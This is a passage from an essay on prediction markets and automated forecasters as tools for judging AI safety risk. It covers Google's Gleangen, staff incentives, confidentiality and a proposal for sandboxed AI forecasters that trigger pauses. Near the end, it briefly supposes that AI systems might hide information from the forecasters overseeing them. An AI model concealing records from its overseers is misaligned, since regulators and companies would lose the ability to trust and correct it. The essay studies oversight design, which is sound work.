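However, the internal price is itself confidential information. Suppose an AI company's staff put an 80% chance on a model's release by June, while a public contract that pays $1 if this happens costs 30 cents. Any employee who sees the internal price can expect to make 50 cents on each contract they buy. A company that opens an internal market therefore needs stricter rules about trading on public ones, and perhaps should require participants to disclose their accounts.

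### Public markets funded by AI companies

In Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh propose that AI companies, other large technology companies and donors pay for public markets on AI's economic effects. The contracts would cover AI capabilities, as well as employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. Official US statistics on about 830 occupations would settle many of the labor questions.

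Traders avoid empty markets, so a new market may never attract any. A sponsor can get trading started by offering to take either side of each contract, but it may lose money on those bets. Fradkin and his co-authors prefer that the sponsor pay people who post offers to buy and sell at prices close together. Other traders still risk their own money, unlike the economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute paid just to answer a survey. Nobody knows how much the sponsor would have to pay to produce accurate prices.

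Everyone, including students choosing a career, could see the markets' results. But the markets would mostly reflect what outsiders believe about jobs, and the sponsoring companies' safety staff would have to avoid trading any contract they had confidential information about.

Extending the idea to safety incidents would be hard. Empiricrafting lists four requirements for a good contract: people must be able to check the outcome, the data must keep appearing in the same form, no trader should be able to influence the outcome, and enough people must care about it. Security lapses at AI companies often fail the second requirement because outsiders learn of them only if the company chooses to report them. The third would also be hard to meet because a small number of staff could cause or prevent a lapse.

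The range of traders may matter more than the choice of sponsors. A reader who trades on such markets warned that a few sponsors with similar views could produce a price that suggests confidence but adds no information. But that would happen only if the sponsors' own views set the price, and outsiders can still bet against sponsors who pay for liquidity.

### Staff markets beside automated forecasters

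Abaluck would instead collect information from inside the companies, partly through internal markets. Staff would trade with seed money, which should bring in employees who know something but wouldn't otherwise bother to bet, and give well-informed traders someone to trade with.

Requiring employees to trade doesn't ensure that they reveal their opinions. An employee could buy equal numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts, since a pair costs $1 and pays $1 whatever happens. To prevent this, the company would have to count only the difference between the two holdings toward the requirement. Even then, someone with no opinion might bet at random, which adds noise to the price but gives others a reason to correct it.

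Abaluck's proposal centers on AI models that forecast dangerous events and have read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. A government agency or its contractor would run them. Each model would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company deploys its next system. The companies wouldn't be told which models were in use, to make collusion harder.

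These forecasters would work in secure environments with no outgoing network connection. Regulators would see a dashboard of probabilities and could review sealed explanations. If the estimated risk crossed a threshold, the company would have to pause development until the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. Abaluck doesn't specify the threshold, but thinks an extinction risk above 10% within a year would clearly demand action.

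The trigger makes the forecasts harder to check. If it is set at 10% and works as intended, the company stops whenever the models forecast a higher risk. The question then lapses, so nobody finds out whether the warning was justified, and only the lower forecasts are scored. The more frequent validation events partly solve this, since forecasting a benchmark result doesn't stop anyone from running the benchmark.

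A trigger would also give staff more reason to distort their own market if regulators or the automated forecasters used its price. Pushing a correct price of 15% down to 5% costs about $700 on average in the log-score market from earlier examples, while a pause could cost employees with shares far more. The staff market would be safer as a source of advice than as part of the trigger.

No published study has tested either component on AI catastrophes. Abaluck says researchers must first show that models with inside information can beat public forecasts of these validation events, then compare those models with superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions.

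### Why company markets rarely last

Google has tried internal prediction markets twice. The first closed in 2011. Its early prices were too optimistic about the company's own projects, and its creators had hoped to launch it publicly, but gambling law prevented this. Dan Schwarz, a Google engineer, started the second, Gleangen, in April 2020 and later found the same optimism in its prices. He describes Gleangen in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024).

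By late 2022, about 15,000 people, or 8% of Google's employees, had placed a bet on Gleangen, but only a little over 1,000 traded each month, roughly one employee in 190. At that rate, an AI company with 100 safety researchers couldn't count on even one of them trading in a given month. Gleangen reached this level only after Schwarz had spent 18 months writing and resolving more than a thousand markets alongside his job, and a weekend hanging flyers in bathrooms.

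Choosing useful questions was just as hard. In 2022 Gleangen ran a contest on large language models, with questions such as whether Google would build them into Gmail by spring 2023. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schwarz realized executives would have cared much more about what Microsoft and OpenAI were going to do.

In his view, forecasts of a competitor's progress have almost none of the operational and political problems that forecasts of a company's own progress have. Google's employees had also shown no optimism about outside events. But such forecasts aren't enough for a safety team, because a company can't decide whether to release its own model by forecasting somebody else's. Questions about rivals might be a good way to teach researchers the system and build up their records before the company asks about its own products.

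Reluctance to share data was another obstacle. Before starting Gleangen, Schwarz built a prototype at Waymo, the self-driving car company, to forecast safety metrics that different divisions measured differently. A vice president agreed that it would help the divisions share these metrics, but said his own division was trying to restrict such information. At Google, managers who forecast the need for data centers accepted that a market would probably be more accurate, but they had stronger reasons to want forecasts they could explain and adjust.

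Yagudin and colleagues found that many large companies had tried prediction markets but usually soon dropped them. Hewlett-Packard's market, for instance, seems to have ended when the company's collaboration with outside academics ended. Yagudin and colleagues are more confident that these markets don't last than they are about why.

Cost is one possible reason. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, their time costs between $1,000 and $40,000. By comparison, the company in the earlier example, which opened its market at a 5% risk, expected to pay at most about $2,000 in rewards. The benefit is also hard to see. If better forecasts cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 5% to 4%, they prevent an average of one incident a century, too few for a manager to notice.

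Companies may also resist prediction markets because the markets take away managers' excuses. A manager who misses a deadline can usually say that nobody saw the problem coming, but not if a market had put the chance of meeting it at 20% for two months. Yagudin and colleagues attribute this explanation to Hanson, and Schwarz also lists managers' desire for deniability among the known obstacles. Sempere gives more weight to high costs and weak performance, because companies readily buy statistical forecasting software that can be just as embarrassing.

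Sempere also argues that if these markets were as good as academics claim, companies like Google and Microsoft would have kept using them. Yagudin disagrees because many good management techniques spread slowly. The argument is also weaker for AI risk, because companies keep tools that benefit them, while much of the benefit of an accurate risk estimate goes to people outside the company. A market could therefore be a net benefit to society even if no company chose to run one.

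Anthropic announced an internal market in summer 2024 with a "focus on decision-makers", which was too recent for Schwarz to judge.

### Secrets, lawsuits and anonymity

Safety staff work with information that their employers protect closely. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers, saying they had violated its rules for sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They were safety researchers accused of sharing such information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

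A probability can also reveal a secret. Suppose a company publishes the price from its staff market, and the risk of an incident jumps from 5% to 30% overnight. Outsiders can calculate that someone has found evidence about eight times as likely if an incident is coming as if it isn't. If the price of an on-time release falls the same day, they can guess that a safety test went badly. The company could publish monthly averages instead, or show the live price only to the people who decide on releases, but the public would get its warning late or not at all.

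Prices in an internal market may also become evidence. In a US lawsuit, plaintiffs can usually demand relevant company records. If a model causes serious harm a week after the company's staff put the risk at 15%, the price history will show that the company knew of the danger and when. An estimate given in conversation leaves no such record. A low price could help the company's defense just as much, so lawyers might accept markets on harmless subjects and advise against those most likely to produce bad news.

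This lets an employer bias the results without changing anyone's forecast. It can ask whether a model will cause a million deaths, which will get a reassuringly low estimate, and never ask whether outsiders will break the model's safeguards within a month. Payment by a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honest answers but doesn't affect which questions are asked. Wording alone can also hide a lot, as in Anthropic's employee survey, where the lowest option covered everything below 50%. A company that wants outsiders to trust its estimates could let an independent body write some of the questions, and could publish a list of those it refused to ask.

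Anonymity would protect researchers who fear their managers' reaction. Yagudin and colleagues think an anonymous bet is much less threatening than speaking up, though convincing employees that it really is anonymous takes work. Anonymity also weakens public recognition, one of the cheapest incentives. The materials company whose market had almost no bias paid no prizes but publicized the names of its best traders.

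Lasting pseudonyms would preserve part of this incentive. An outside administrator could keep the list of names, pay the researchers, publish each pseudonym's record and check whether people with shares forecast lower risks. But in a team of twelve, colleagues may easily guess who moved the price, for example if only Ana ran Tuesday's test and the forecast risk jumps on Wednesday.

### Outsiders and AI models as a check

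Outside forecasters don't have to please a manager at the company and usually don't own its shares. Yagudin and colleagues consider them better than an internal market for questions that require little inside knowledge. In 2021 they estimated that a tournament or a large set of questions on Metaculus would cost about $1,000 to $5,000. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm that employs superforecasters, charged much more but could keep its forecasts confidential. Metaculus now runs a tournament on automation and jobs with a $35,000 prize pool, including $5,000 for useful comments. It also pays forecasters from the top 0.2% of its community to share their reasoning.

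AI forecasters are cheaper than people and can update their forecasts every day. But as of June 2026, the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters, according to Abaluck's comparison using ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions.

Abaluck had to make this comparison indirectly, because people had answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that set, and GPT-4.1 answered the later ones. On questions both models answered, GPT-4.1's squared error was consistently about 0.015 lower, and Abaluck used this difference to put the 2024 and 2025–26 results on a common scale. This adjustment is reasonable, but it is based on six rounds of questions. Developers have also released stronger models since June, so the gap between models and superforecasters may have closed.

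Neither kind of outsider can simply overrule the staff. If a panel of superforecasters puts a risk at 10% and the safety team puts it at 4%, the team may be optimistic or may know about a safeguard the panel hasn't seen. To help tell which, the company or a regulator could run an automated forecaster twice, once with only public information and once with the internal records added. If adding the records lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the team's 4% looks well founded. If it raises the estimate to 12%, someone should ask the team what it knows that isn't in the records.

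The check works only if the records are complete. Abaluck expects that some companies, or even their AI systems, might hide information from the forecasters, and proposes audits and penalties for concealment. A model might also misread a test result that an experienced researcher would understand immediately. A large difference between the staff's estimate and the model's is therefore a reason to bring in a human reviewer with access to the same evidence, rather than simply use the model's estimate.
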